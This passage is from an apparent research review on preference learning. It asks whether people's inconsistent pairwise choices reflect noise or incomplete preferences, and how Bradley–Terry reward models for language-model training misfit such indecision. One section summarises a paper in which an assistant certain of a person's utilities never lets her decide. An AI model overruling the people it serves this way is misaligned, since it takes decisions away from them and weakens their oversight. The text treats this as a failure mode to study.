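Researchers can also look for the ranking that best fits a person's answers, as in the gift-card experiment, and check whether it needs gaps. But gaps again make a ranking very flexible. One pick from each pair of the three jobs A, A+ and B gives eight possible sets of answers. Complete strict rankings allow six of them. Someone who ranks nothing could give any of the eight, so no set of answers could rule out that she ranks nothing.

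Cajueiro and Ribeiro study a common version of this problem, in which the observer sees only some of the options a person would be willing to choose from a menu. They offer tools for testing whether such choices fit an incomplete preference, and use them to compare complete and incomplete preferences in three existing experiments.

Allowing ties also lets a ranking fit more patterns of choice. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, an earlier analysis of the forced-choice group in the gift-card experiment, Gerasimou (2021) found that most subjects came close to maximizing utility and that their rankings typically contained more than three ties. A researcher who allowed only strict rankings might mistake such people's changing choices for indecision or error.

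### Close in value or different in kind?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that incompleteness could explain their results only if we also assume that preferences are more incomplete near indifference. The multi-utility model already implies something similar. Beth can't rank A against B until both of her evaluations of A have risen or fallen by 4 points, so an economist who fitted the plain average of her evaluations would find that she reversed her choices only when the estimated utilities of A and B differed by less than 4. The finding that people reverse their choices mostly between options of similar utility therefore fits both views.

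The views differ when closeness and conflict come apart. To see this, add two jobs to the example. Job D scores 16 on the first evaluation and 8 on the second, and job E scores 12 on both. Each has an average of 12, well above B's 7.5, but D is slightly worse than B on the second evaluation. The table gives the share of choices that would go to the less popular job in each pair:

| Pair | Gap in average utility | Do the evaluations agree? | Error around the average (β = 1) | Varying tastes (weight drawn from 0 to 1) | No ranking, fair coin |
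| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ and A | 0.5 | yes | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| A and B | 0 | no | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| E and B | 4.5 | yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| D and B | 4.5 | no | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Most of the Zurich lotteries resemble A and B or E and B, so they can't distinguish the explanations well. But one pair, a choice between 103 and 98 points for certain, resembles A+ and A. This gap is as small as those in the hard pairs, so a model that adds the same noise to every utility predicts frequent reversals. Only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent.

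Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recognize this as a problem for the usual noise models. They point to models in which the noise affects a taste, such as how much a person dislikes risk, so that she always takes the larger sum. But because tastes vary in these models, they keep the link between close utilities and reversals by giving up the single settled ranking. The students may also have been consistent because it is easy to see that 103 is more than 98, rather than because the choice involved no conflict.

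A further experiment changed closeness while leaving conflict roughly the same. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 225 people the 37 pairs twice, once with a "tax" that halved every prize, and offered a free coin toss each time. Halving the prizes brings the utilities closer together. But if each of Beth's utility functions is a power of the prize, it doesn't change how any of them ranks the options, so she is undecided about the same pairs. People chose the coin toss in 4.7 percent of untaxed decisions and 5.5 percent of taxed ones.

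This small increase supports the idea that closeness matters, but closeness may not fully explain it. On the easy pairs, the share of choices that went to the coin rose from 4.2 to 8.7 percent. Even after the tax, those pairs were further apart in expected value than the untaxed hard pairs, where people took the coin only 4.7 percent of the time. Some people may have taken the coin more often because the tax lowered the stakes and made them care less about the decision.

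Manghi and colleagues present the best evidence that conflict contributes to inconsistent choice. They call a pair of lotteries conflicting if expected value, the chance of winning nothing and the chance of winning the top prize don't all favour the same lottery. When they left out pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, the odds that students changed an answer were about 2.4 times as high on conflicting pairs as on the others.

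Closeness in expected value and conflict both seem to matter, although Manghi and colleagues conclude that closeness doesn't drive the changes. One of their analyses supports that conclusion, but in the analysis that includes conflict, each extra unit of difference in expected value lowers the odds of a changed answer by about 20 percent. The estimates come from only seven pairs, so it is hard to separate conflict from anything else those pairs have in common. Expected value is also an imperfect measure of how close two options are for people who dislike risk.

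When Manghi and colleagues allowed the effect of conflict to depend on which lottery a student chose, the effect appeared only when she chose the one with the better chance of the top prize. They interpret this as a strategy of occasionally trying for the high stake. But if most students start with the safer lottery, most of their changes will be towards the riskier one, whatever the cause. In their formula, people are also more likely to vary their answers when a weighted sum of the lotteries' attributes comes out nearly equal. Conflict is therefore a reason two options end up close in value, which is compatible with the strength-of-preference view.

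In the Zurich experiment, people changed their answers most often on the pairs for which they most often requested mixtures, with a correlation of 0.97. The two behaviours probably share a cause, which could be closeness, conflict or both.

Pooled data can create a false impression of conflict. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61 percent of the time. If one person had made all these choices, closeness in value could not explain them, because that person should choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least as often as over M&M's.

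The pattern resembles the one for A+, A and B, but it could arise without anyone being undecided if 39 percent of people always put Fruit Snacks first and most people prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si developed a test that allows for such differences between people and applied it to this experiment and one on judging images. In both, differences between people explained the violations well without assuming that any comparison was especially difficult. Evidence about conflict therefore needs to come from repeated choices by the same person.

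### What each study counts

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that people bought a coin in 4.5 percent of decisions, while Agranov and Ortoleva report that 29 percent of people bought one at least once. In the newer experiment, by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 56 of the 221 people (25 percent) bought at least one. The two shares of people are nearly the same, though the newer experiment gave people more chances to buy.

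Nielsen and Rigotti's two figures for "I don't know" differ because 39 percent is a share of participants and 3 percent is a share of answers. Halevy and colleagues' 30 percent is a share of the rounds in which people mixed, so it can't be compared directly with either figure. In the table, a "case" is one person facing one pair of lotteries.

| Study | What it counts | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
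| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Zurich | subjects who changed an answer at least once | 97% |
| | cases with a changed answer in four repeats | 19% |
| | cases in which the subject asked for a mixture | 25% |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, priced coin | decisions in which the subject bought a coin | 4.5% |
| | subjects who bought a coin at least once | 25% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | subjects who bought a coin at least once | 29% |
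| Adeney | first-part questions skipped | 10–15% |
| | mixtures that fit noisy preferences | 76–78% (60–68% by chance) |
| Manghi and colleagues | repeated answers to hard questions, asked in a row, that differ from the first | 27% |
| Halevy and colleagues | rounds with mixing that neither indifference nor convex preferences explain | 30% |
| Gerasimou | subjects whom incomplete preferences explain best | 22% |
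| Nielsen and Rigotti | answers of "I don't know" | 3% |
| | subjects who gave that answer at least once | 39% |

None of these estimates measures the share of inconsistency that indecision causes. In the Zurich data, indecision could explain at most about two thirds of inconsistency, if undecided people are equally likely to choose either option. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, reported ties and gaps could explain only about 9 percent of intransitive choices, but that figure leaves out any gaps that people didn't report.

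## What does a preference learner get wrong when it treats indecision as noise?

Most preference learners assume that a person has a complete ranking and sometimes answers wrongly. The learner searches for the utilities that make a person's pairwise choices most likely under the Boltzmann model, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model when it is applied to pairs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model is the most common basis for the reward models used to train language models. A reward model gives each possible response a score, which serves as its utility, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

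Because only differences in utility matter in this model, the learner infers from an even split between two options that they are equally good. That is correct for someone facing a tie, but not for Beth, who tosses a coin when her two evaluations disagree. The mistake also causes errors about pairs that Beth can rank.

### Three jobs and no utilities that fit

Suppose a learner observes Beth choosing among the three jobs, with equally many choices from each pair. She picks A+ over A 98 percent of the time, with a few slips, and picks B half the time when the alternative is A or A+. The even splits imply that A and A+ are both exactly as good as B, and so as good as each other. But the 98 percent implies that A+ is better than A by ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89, when β is 1. No three utilities can fit both results, so the best fit is a compromise between them.

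Let a⁺, a and b be the utilities of the jobs, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) be the chance of choosing an option whose utility is higher by x. The best fit is where the derivatives of the log-likelihood are zero. As *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains, this happens when the model predicts as many wins for each option as the learner observed:

- A+: σ(a⁺ − a) + σ(a⁺ − b) = 0.98 + 0.50
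- A: σ(a − a⁺) + σ(a − b) = 0.02 + 0.50
- B: σ(b − a⁺) + σ(b − a) = 0.50 + 0.50

Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the condition for B holds only if b is halfway between a and a⁺. If d is the distance from b to either one, the condition for A+ becomes σ(2d) + σ(d) = 1.48. The solution is d ≈ 0.72, because σ(1.44) ≈ 0.81 and σ(0.72) ≈ 0.67. The condition for A then also holds.

| Choice | Beth | Best-fitting Boltzmann model |
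| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ over A | 98% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 67% |
| A over B | 50% | 33% |

The fitted utilities rank A+ above B above A, although Beth does not rank B against either. They also understate her one firm preference, for A+ over A. The model predicts she would turn down a raise for the identical job about one time in five, but she does so one time in fifty.

More answers would not fix this, and the mix of questions changes the result. If the data contain ten times as many choices between A+ and A as between each of the other pairs, the fitted chance of choosing A+ over A rises to 95 percent, but the chance of choosing A+ over B also rises, to 81 percent, because the learner wrongly treats evidence about the raise as evidence about B. If the two pairs with B are ten times as common instead, these chances are 58 and 54 percent. The learned utilities therefore depend partly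 on which questions the experimenter asked.

A fit like this can contradict the majority choice on a pair. Suppose people choose X over Y 55 percent of the time, X over Z 55 percent of the time and Y over Z 73 percent of the time. The best-fitting utilities put Y slightly above X because people chose Y over Z so often. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a formula for such cases.

The worst errors can occur on pairs missing from the learner's data. Let B+ be job B with a small raise. Beth takes B+ over B 98 percent of the time, and splits evenly between A+ and B and between A and B+. The Boltzmann model fits these choices perfectly, with A+ equal to B, A equal to B+, and B+ better than B by 3.89. But these utilities also make A better than A+ by 3.89, so the model predicts that Beth will choose A over A+, turning down the raise, 98 percent of the time. A learner given the salaries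 could avoid this error by assuming that people prefer more pay. Learners often have no such safeguard when people compare two essays or two pieces of advice.

### What the pattern does and does not reveal

Beth's choices among the three jobs violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require her to choose A+ over B at least 98 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes, so changing β would not make the model fit her choices.

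A learner could notice the violation and switch to a more flexible model. It would be a mistake to conclude from the better fit that Beth's preferences are incomplete, because models with complete preferences can fit the same choices. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models of the form

P(x chosen over y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x, y))

where F is an increasing function such as σ, and d(x, y) measures how different the options are. The more they differ, the closer the choices are to an even split. This class includes some models with correlated noise. If a person misjudges A and A+ in the same way, the errors mostly cancel when she compares the two, but not when she compares either with B.

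Suppose a person's utilities for A, B and A+ are 7.5, 7.75 and 8. The distance between A and A+ is 0.13, and B is at a distance of 6 from each of them. If F is the logistic function σ, she chooses A+ over A 98 percent of the time, A+ over B 51 percent of the time and A over B 49 percent of the time. She has a complete ranking, but it would take thousands of choices to tell her apart from Beth. Ann, whose tastes change, has exactly the same choice frequencies as Beth if Ann also slips 2 percent of the time.

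Violations of strong stochastic transitivity also occur where tastes play no part. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. People picked it 85 percent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 percent of the time over the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal ones, so strong stochastic transitivity required 85 percent in both cases. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) built a model that drops the condition, and it outperformed Bradley–Terry on real data. They had in mind games that call for several skills, where the data are wins and losses rather than choices.

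Reward models usually combine answers from many people, so differing tastes could also explain a violation, as they did in the snack experiment. But some patterns can't come from differing tastes alone. Si shows this for shares of 90 percent for X over Y, 90 percent for Y over Z and only 60 percent for X over Z, if each person satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

### When does the mistake matter?

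Treating indecision as noise does little harm if a person can rank nearly all the options, because a few even splits will barely move the fitted utilities. It also does little harm when the aim is to predict average behaviour. The conditions above imply that the model matches each job's overall share of wins exactly, at 74 percent for A+, 50 percent for B and 26 percent for A.

Checking how often the model picks the option Beth chose would not reveal the problem. The fitted utilities favour A+ over A, A+ over B and B over A, which matches her choices 98, 50 and 50 percent of the time. The average is 66 percent, and no model could do better, because Beth splits evenly on two of the three pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy and the strength of the learned preferences. The researchers randomly swapped some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels before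 training two reward models. Swapping 16 percent of the labels for one model, and 33 percent for the other, halved the average difference in score between chosen and rejected responses, but accuracy did not fall in proportion. Beth's even splits have a similar effect on training, because half of her answers favour each option.

The mistake is more serious when a learner uses the utilities to trade one kind of good against another. Suppose it assumes that Beth values a job at w times its first score plus 1 − w times its second, and estimates w from one even split. Her even split between A, at (10, 5), and B, at (6, 9), gives a w of 1/2. But she also splits evenly when A scores 3 points more on both evaluations, which gives a w of 1/8, and when it scores 3 points less on both, which gives 7/8. Depending on which pair she was offered, the learner would conclude that a point on the first evaluation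 is worth anything from a seventh of a point to seven points on the second.

Strong optimization magnifies such errors. A system that can design any job whose two scores add up to 15 will choose one that scores 15 and 0 if its estimate of w is 0.52, and one that scores 0 and 15 if the estimate is 0.48. Beth might currently have a job that scores 7 and 8, and she doesn't prefer either extreme to it. Small chance variations in her coin tosses determine which extreme the system chooses.

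Choosing the worse of two options is a small mistake when people split evenly because the options are nearly equal in value. Si points out that the mistake may be large if people split evenly because the comparison is hard, since one option may then be much better than the other.

A learner that mistakes indecision for error may also be too ready to overrule people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, combines them with weights that vary a little each time. To an observer who assumes a single utility function, she seems to make random errors. Each function gives a gap in utility between the two options, and the size of the apparent errors is proportional to the difference between these gaps. For A+ and A, the gap is half a point on both functions, so she appears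 to make no errors. For A and B, the gaps are 4 and −4, so her apparent errors are large.

The paper then considers an assistant that can carry out a plan, leave things as they are, or let the person decide. If the assistant is certain of the person's utilities and believes that she sometimes errs, it gains nothing by asking her, because at best she will pick what it would have picked anyway. It would therefore never let Beth decide between A and B, even though her supposed errors come from having no ranking of the two. An assistant that was unsure of her utilities might still ask.

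### Who should get the kidney?

Researchers have proposed using people's moral judgments to guide AI systems that allocate scarce medical resources. They usually collect these judgments once, by asking people to choose between pairs of patients. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would give the same answers again. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, judging 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, but the order of the patients and their features varied.

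In the larger study, the 52 participants gave their more common answer over 99 percent of the time on the three uncontroversial pairs and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Someone who tossed a fair coin 20 times would score about 59 percent on this measure, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Even if everyone else always gave the same answer, at most slightly more than a third of the participants could have been tossing coins on any one controversial pair.

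Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores (correlation 0.43). As with the lotteries in Zurich, either indecision or error between nearly equal options could explain this.

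The researchers then trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for models of two different people. These figures understate how consistent people are, because each model learned from only 60 choices. Even when the choices came from a fixed rule applied without error, models from different sessions agreed only 88 percent of the time.

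*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their more common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. In the most stable pairs, the patients differed on all eight features, but seven of them favoured the same patient. People were less stable on pairs that differed on only four features, with two favouring each patient. This comparison helps separate the effect of conflict between features from the effect of the amount of information, but not from the effect of closeness, because balanced features also bring the patients closer in overall value.

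Models trained on each person's own choices made more mistakes for people whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot than for people who were stable in both respects. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model can't predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. Another 55 people often changed their answers although their fitted models stayed fairly similar. We might expect this pattern from people with steady values who face choices those values don't settle, but mistakes in answering would produce much the same pattern. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal why people change their answers.

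Boerstler and colleagues think that asking once is enough when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable or the answers are likely to be clear. For kidney allocation, they recommend repeating the difficult questions. Those questions pose a dilemma for any learner, because their answers reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another but are also the least stable.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

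Developers of language models often measure whether annotators, the people who compare or rate responses for training, agree with one another, but seldom ask the same annotator twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets with 100-point scales, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29 percent of the time.

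The researchers sorted 44 of the PRISM inconsistencies, all involving exact repeats, by their likely cause. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no real opinion. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The first category resembles having no ranking, and the second resembles acting on a passing impulse. But the researchers classified the cases largely by content, so the 25 non-attitudes are not independent evidence that the annotators lacked a preference. Someone can also use a rating scale differently on two occasions without changing which response she prefers.

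Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model, such as one that gives each annotator her own error rate, could not account for all of this, because less consistent annotators' ratings are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. These reversals don't establish that the remaining annotators were right, and the researchers leave open whether removing annotators would improve a reward model.

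A more direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two answers to their own past questions to ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later:

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
| --- | --- |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
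| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With so few comparisons, the difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be chance. If it is real, it fits the strength-of-preference view, but people still failed to repeat a quarter of their strong preferences. The researchers responded by using only the "much better" answers for their reward model. This probably gives cleaner data, but the model will still assign scores to pairs that people find hard to rank.

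Annotators are consistent at some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and their ratings were highly stable. Judging similarity doesn't require weighing one virtue against another, so we would expect similarity ratings to be more stable than preferences if conflict between values causes some of the instability in preferences. However, the two studies differ in many other ways.

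Some datasets let annotators report a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, the median tie rate across pairs of models was 11 percent, rising to 21 percent for pairs with nearly equal numbers of wins. This supports reading a tie as "about equally good". But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes that a draw means the two models are equally strong, and found that rating systems predicted results better when they ignored draws.

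How a learner handles ties matters more if some of them are indecision. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes a method in which a reported tie pushes the difference between the two scores towards zero. If Beth answered "tie" whenever B was on offer, this would pull the scores of A and A+ towards B's, and so towards each other, just as her coin tosses did. Dropping the ties would preserve her preference for the raise but leave the learner with no evidence about how to score B.

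How a learner handles ties matters less when the ties are genuine. In *RENEW* (2026), an automatic judge compared predictions by how far they were from the truth, so a tie meant that two predictions had the same error. Dropping these ties instead of counting them as half a win for each side made only a small, inconsistent difference. But people who press a tie button may mean either that two responses are equally good or that they can't rank them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) would let people say which they mean by adding "incomparable" as a separate answer.

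## What should a learner infer about someone who has no settled ranking?

To avoid the mistakes described in the previous section, a learner needs a way to record that Beth does not rank job A against job B. Researchers have proposed several, and each makes an assumption about what a missing ranking means. The assumption matters most when a system has to act for Beth, because it should act differently if she has a ranking it can't see than if she will never have one.

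### What does asking for a coin mean?

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, weekly alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In their first study, 60 people had to pick a patient in each of 15 questions, and another 62 could ask for a coin flip instead.

| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the less popular patient | Requests for a coin |
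| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had to pick | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could ask for a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The less popular patient gets 11 percent of the votes if a learner drops the 275 requests for a coin flip, and 23 percent if it splits each request equally between the patients. The figure was 17 percent among people who had to pick, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both methods statistically (p < 0.01). If the group that had to pick was otherwise like the group offered a coin flip, the people who asked for one would have picked the less popular patient about 29 percent of the time when forced to choose, so they leaned the same way as everyone else but less strongly.

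Some requests for a coin flip don't seem to come from conflicting values. When two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker if they had to pick, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. Perhaps they thought one drink was too small a difference to decide who gets a kidney. A learner trained on the forced choices would learn a firm preference against people who drink slightly more.

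McElfresh and colleagues then modelled five possible causes of indecision. In each model, a person gives each of the three answers a score S, adds random noise, and gives the answer with the highest total. This leads to a formula like the Boltzmann one:

P(coin) = exp(S<sub>coin</sub>) / [exp(S<sub>x</sub>) + exp(S<sub>y</sub>) + exp(S<sub>coin</sub>)]

The models differ only in the scores. Here u is the person's utility and λ is a threshold that the learner estimates for her.

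| Cause of indecision | Score for x | Score for the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The options are too similar | u(x) − u(y) | λ |
| The options are too different | u(x) − u(y) | twice the size of the utility gap, minus λ |
| Neither option is good enough | u(x) | λ |
| Both options are attractive | u(x) | twice the lower utility, minus λ |
| The features conflict | x's advantage over y on its worst feature | λ |

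The similarity and conflict models give different results for the three jobs. In the next table, the similarity model has λ = 1 and uses the plain average of Beth's two evaluations as utility, while the conflict model has λ = 0 and treats the evaluations as two features.

| Chance of asking for a coin | A or B | A+ or B | A+ or A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Conflict | 96% | 96% | 31% |

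The gap in average utility is half a point both for A+ against B and for A+ against A, so the similarity model treats the two pairs the same way. Only the conflict model distinguishes the pair she can rank from the pairs she can't.

The models also cover forced choice. A person who would have asked for a coin either draws again until she gets a definite answer, with probability q, or picks at random. If p<sub>x</sub>, p<sub>y</sub> and p<sub>coin</sub> are her probabilities when a coin is on offer, her chance of picking x when it isn't is

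q · p<sub>x</sub> / (p<sub>x</sub> + p<sub>y</sub>) + (1 − q) · (p<sub>x</sub> + p<sub>coin</sub>/2)

In the second study, each person judged 40 random pairs of patients. The researchers fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. Among the 106 people who asked for a coin flip at least once, the similarity model predicted best for 29, the model with two attractive options for 22, the ordinary logit model for 5, and the conflict model for nobody. A small neural network was best for 30 people, but it did badly for most of the others and doesn't explain why anyone hesitates.

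The failure of the conflict model is weaker evidence against incomplete preferences than it may seem, because the model is an extreme version of the idea. With a threshold of zero, it favours the coin unless one patient is better on all three of age, drinking and dependents, which happens in only about a quarter of random pairs. A person like Beth could have two evaluations that each weigh all three features and disagree only about the weights. She would then be undecided much less often. The study didn't test a model of that kind.

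The researchers learned even less about causes from forced choices. In one model, people hesitate because the options are too similar, and in another because they are too different, but the two models predicted the typical person's forced choices equally well. A learner that observes only forced choices is therefore unlikely to find out why someone hesitated.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

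Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, make no assumption about how undecided people choose. They give each option a lower and an upper utility, and a person prefers x to y only if the lower utility of x exceeds the upper utility of y. If the two ranges overlap, the person might choose either.

Suppose 60 percent of people choose job A over job B. Everyone who prefers A chooses it, but some people who can't rank the two may choose it too. The share who prefer A therefore lies between 0 and 60 percent, and the share who prefer B between 0 and 40 percent. A Boltzmann learner with β equal to 1 would instead estimate that A's utility is 0.41 higher than B's.

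These bounds are wide enough to allow everyone to have a ranking, or nobody. To narrow them, Beresteanu and Rigotti use something that affects choices without affecting preferences. In Ohio, the order of candidates on the ballot rotates from precinct to precinct. They studied Lorain County's votes in two 2018 races for the state Supreme Court, in which the ballot did not show the candidates' parties.

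| | Donnelly (against Baldwin) | Stewart (against DeGenaro) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share when listed first | 67.5% | 58.0% |
| Share when listed second | 64.9% | 54.7% |
| Smallest possible share of voters with no ranking | 2.6% | 3.3% |

A voter who prefers Donnelly will vote for him wherever his name appears, so at most 64.9 percent prefer him. By the same reasoning, at most 32.5 percent prefer Baldwin. That leaves at least 2.6 percent who prefer neither.

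This test is clever, but a voter who finds the candidates exactly equal could also follow the ballot order, and so could one who ticks the first box by mistake. Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that exact ties never happen. They also treat their estimates as exact and leave statistical error to later work, although chance differences between precincts could produce similar gaps. The effect of ballot order was small statewide and negative in some counties.

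Blank votes matter much more than ballot order. About a quarter of the people who went to the polls skipped each of these races, compared with at most about 5 percent in races where the ballot named the parties. If every blank means that the voter had no ranking, at least 27 percent of voters had none in the first race. If a blank could mean anything, the minimum falls to 2 percent. Beresteanu and Rigotti find the first reading plausible because these people had already gone to the polls. But many of them might have ranked the candidates at once if someone had told them the parties, so information could probably have filled the gaps in their preferences.

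Allowing for indecision also undermines a common inference about improvements. If everyone has a ranking, raising the pay for A can't lower the share of people who choose it. But if some people are undecided both before and after the raise, A's share might fall because enough of them happen to pick B the second time.

Giving each option a single range can hide a clear preference, though. Job A scores between 5 and 10 for Beth, and A+, the same job with higher pay, scores between 5.5 and 10.5. The ranges overlap, so the model would imply that she can't rank the two. A learner should instead put bounds on the *difference* between two options. A+ beats A by half a point on both evaluations, so the smallest difference is positive and the learner can infer that she prefers A+. Beresteanu and Rigotti use differences this way when they extend their method to Bewley's model.

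### Several utilities, or several rankings

Another approach is to learn the separate evaluations. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, trained a system on menus from which people could choose more than one option. The system assigns each option several utilities and predicts that a person will choose every option that no other option beats:

C(S) = the options x in S for which no y in S is better on every utility

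Beth would tick both A and B from that pair, and A+ and B from all three jobs. The learner doesn't need to know her two evaluations in advance. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) adds a way to estimate how many utilities a person has, by checking which number best predicts choices the learner has not seen.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a test of the method on one student, who made 160 choices among images of ellipses. A model with two utilities predicted with 84 percent accuracy whether the student would accept or reject an option. The student was supposed to favour ellipses that were rounder and better aligned with the axes, but the learned utilities had no labels, so the researchers couldn't tell which one represented roundness and which represented alignment. Similarly, the learner might find that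 Beth evaluates jobs in two ways without finding out that one concerns money and the other her life outside work.

The learned utilities also have no common scale, so a system can check whether the two evaluations agree, but it cannot average the utilities or compare their lowest values.

Ticking two options doesn't always mean that they are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that a person with a single utility may also tick both if she can't detect a small gap between them. Improving one option by a larger amount would tell the two cases apart.

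Procaccia and Shah, in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, describe a person by a probability for each possible ranking. Ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings, but they prove that, to find the ranking with the fewest expected disagreements, a learner only has to ask, for each pair of options, how likely the person is to prefer one to the other. Beth might answer 100 percent for A+ over A and 50 percent for each pair with B. Any ranking that puts A+ above A would then have one expected disagreement with her, wherever it puts B, and any other ranking would have two.

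Procaccia and Shah assume that each person has an actual ranking but is unsure of it because she lacks information or time to think. That assumption fits tentative incompleteness, and it fits Ann, who has a definite ranking whenever she chooses. If Beth has finished thinking and still can't rank the jobs, her "50 percent" isn't a forecast of anything. She may give it only because she was asked for a number.

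### Separating "equal" from "can't compare"

Few recent reward models make this distinction. Models with ties usually follow a formula such as Davidson's from 1970, in which δ is the difference in utility between two options and ν sets how common ties are:

P(tie) = ν / [exp(δ/2) + exp(−δ/2) + ν]

Ties are most likely when δ is zero, so the learner treats a tie as rough equality. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a model with ties to train a video generator, and the training pushes the scores of tied videos together. *SoliReward* (2025) does something similar, but only for ties between two good videos. It aims to use data that the plain Bradley–Terry method discards and to make it harder for the video generator to exploit flaws in the reward model. Neither paper lets annotators say that they can't compare two videos.

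A model like Davidson's can fit a version of Beth who says "tie" nine times in ten when B is on offer and prefers A+ to A 98 percent of the time, but only by placing B halfway between A and A+ and treating gaps of a quarter of a point as hard to notice. If utility rises evenly with pay, the model then predicts that a raise of one full point would end her indecision, whereas Beth would still be undecided after a raise of three points.

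*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* offers four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. With two evaluations, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantage on each. The answers get these scores, which become probabilities in the same way as in the kidney models:

- First option better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
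- Second option better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: β + γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2

The last score grows as the evaluations diverge. Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and multiply Beth's scores by 4 to make her answers less noisy. The model then predicts that she will say "incomparable" almost every time B is an option. Between A+ and A, it predicts that she will choose A+ 66 percent of the time and say "equal" 24 percent of the time.

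The extra answers make learning harder. With the usual two answers and a simple utility function, a computer can reliably find the best fit. The paper proves that no model that behaves sensibly for all four answers has convexity, the mathematical property that normally guarantees this. A learner may therefore settle on a mediocre fit, and the resulting error may remain however many answers it collects. The paper gives a procedure that finds the best fit for two evaluations but leaves the problem open for three.

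With two evaluations, the learner can recover both from the answers, apart from their labels and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of evaluations produce exactly the same answers, though the learner can still recover their sum. A designer might be tempted to maximize only that sum, but this would restore the complete ranking that the four answers were meant to avoid.

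The paper illustrates its method in a simulated grid world. Evidence that people can use both labels comes from Nielsen and Rigotti, whose participants used "the same" and "I don't know" for different kinds of pairs.

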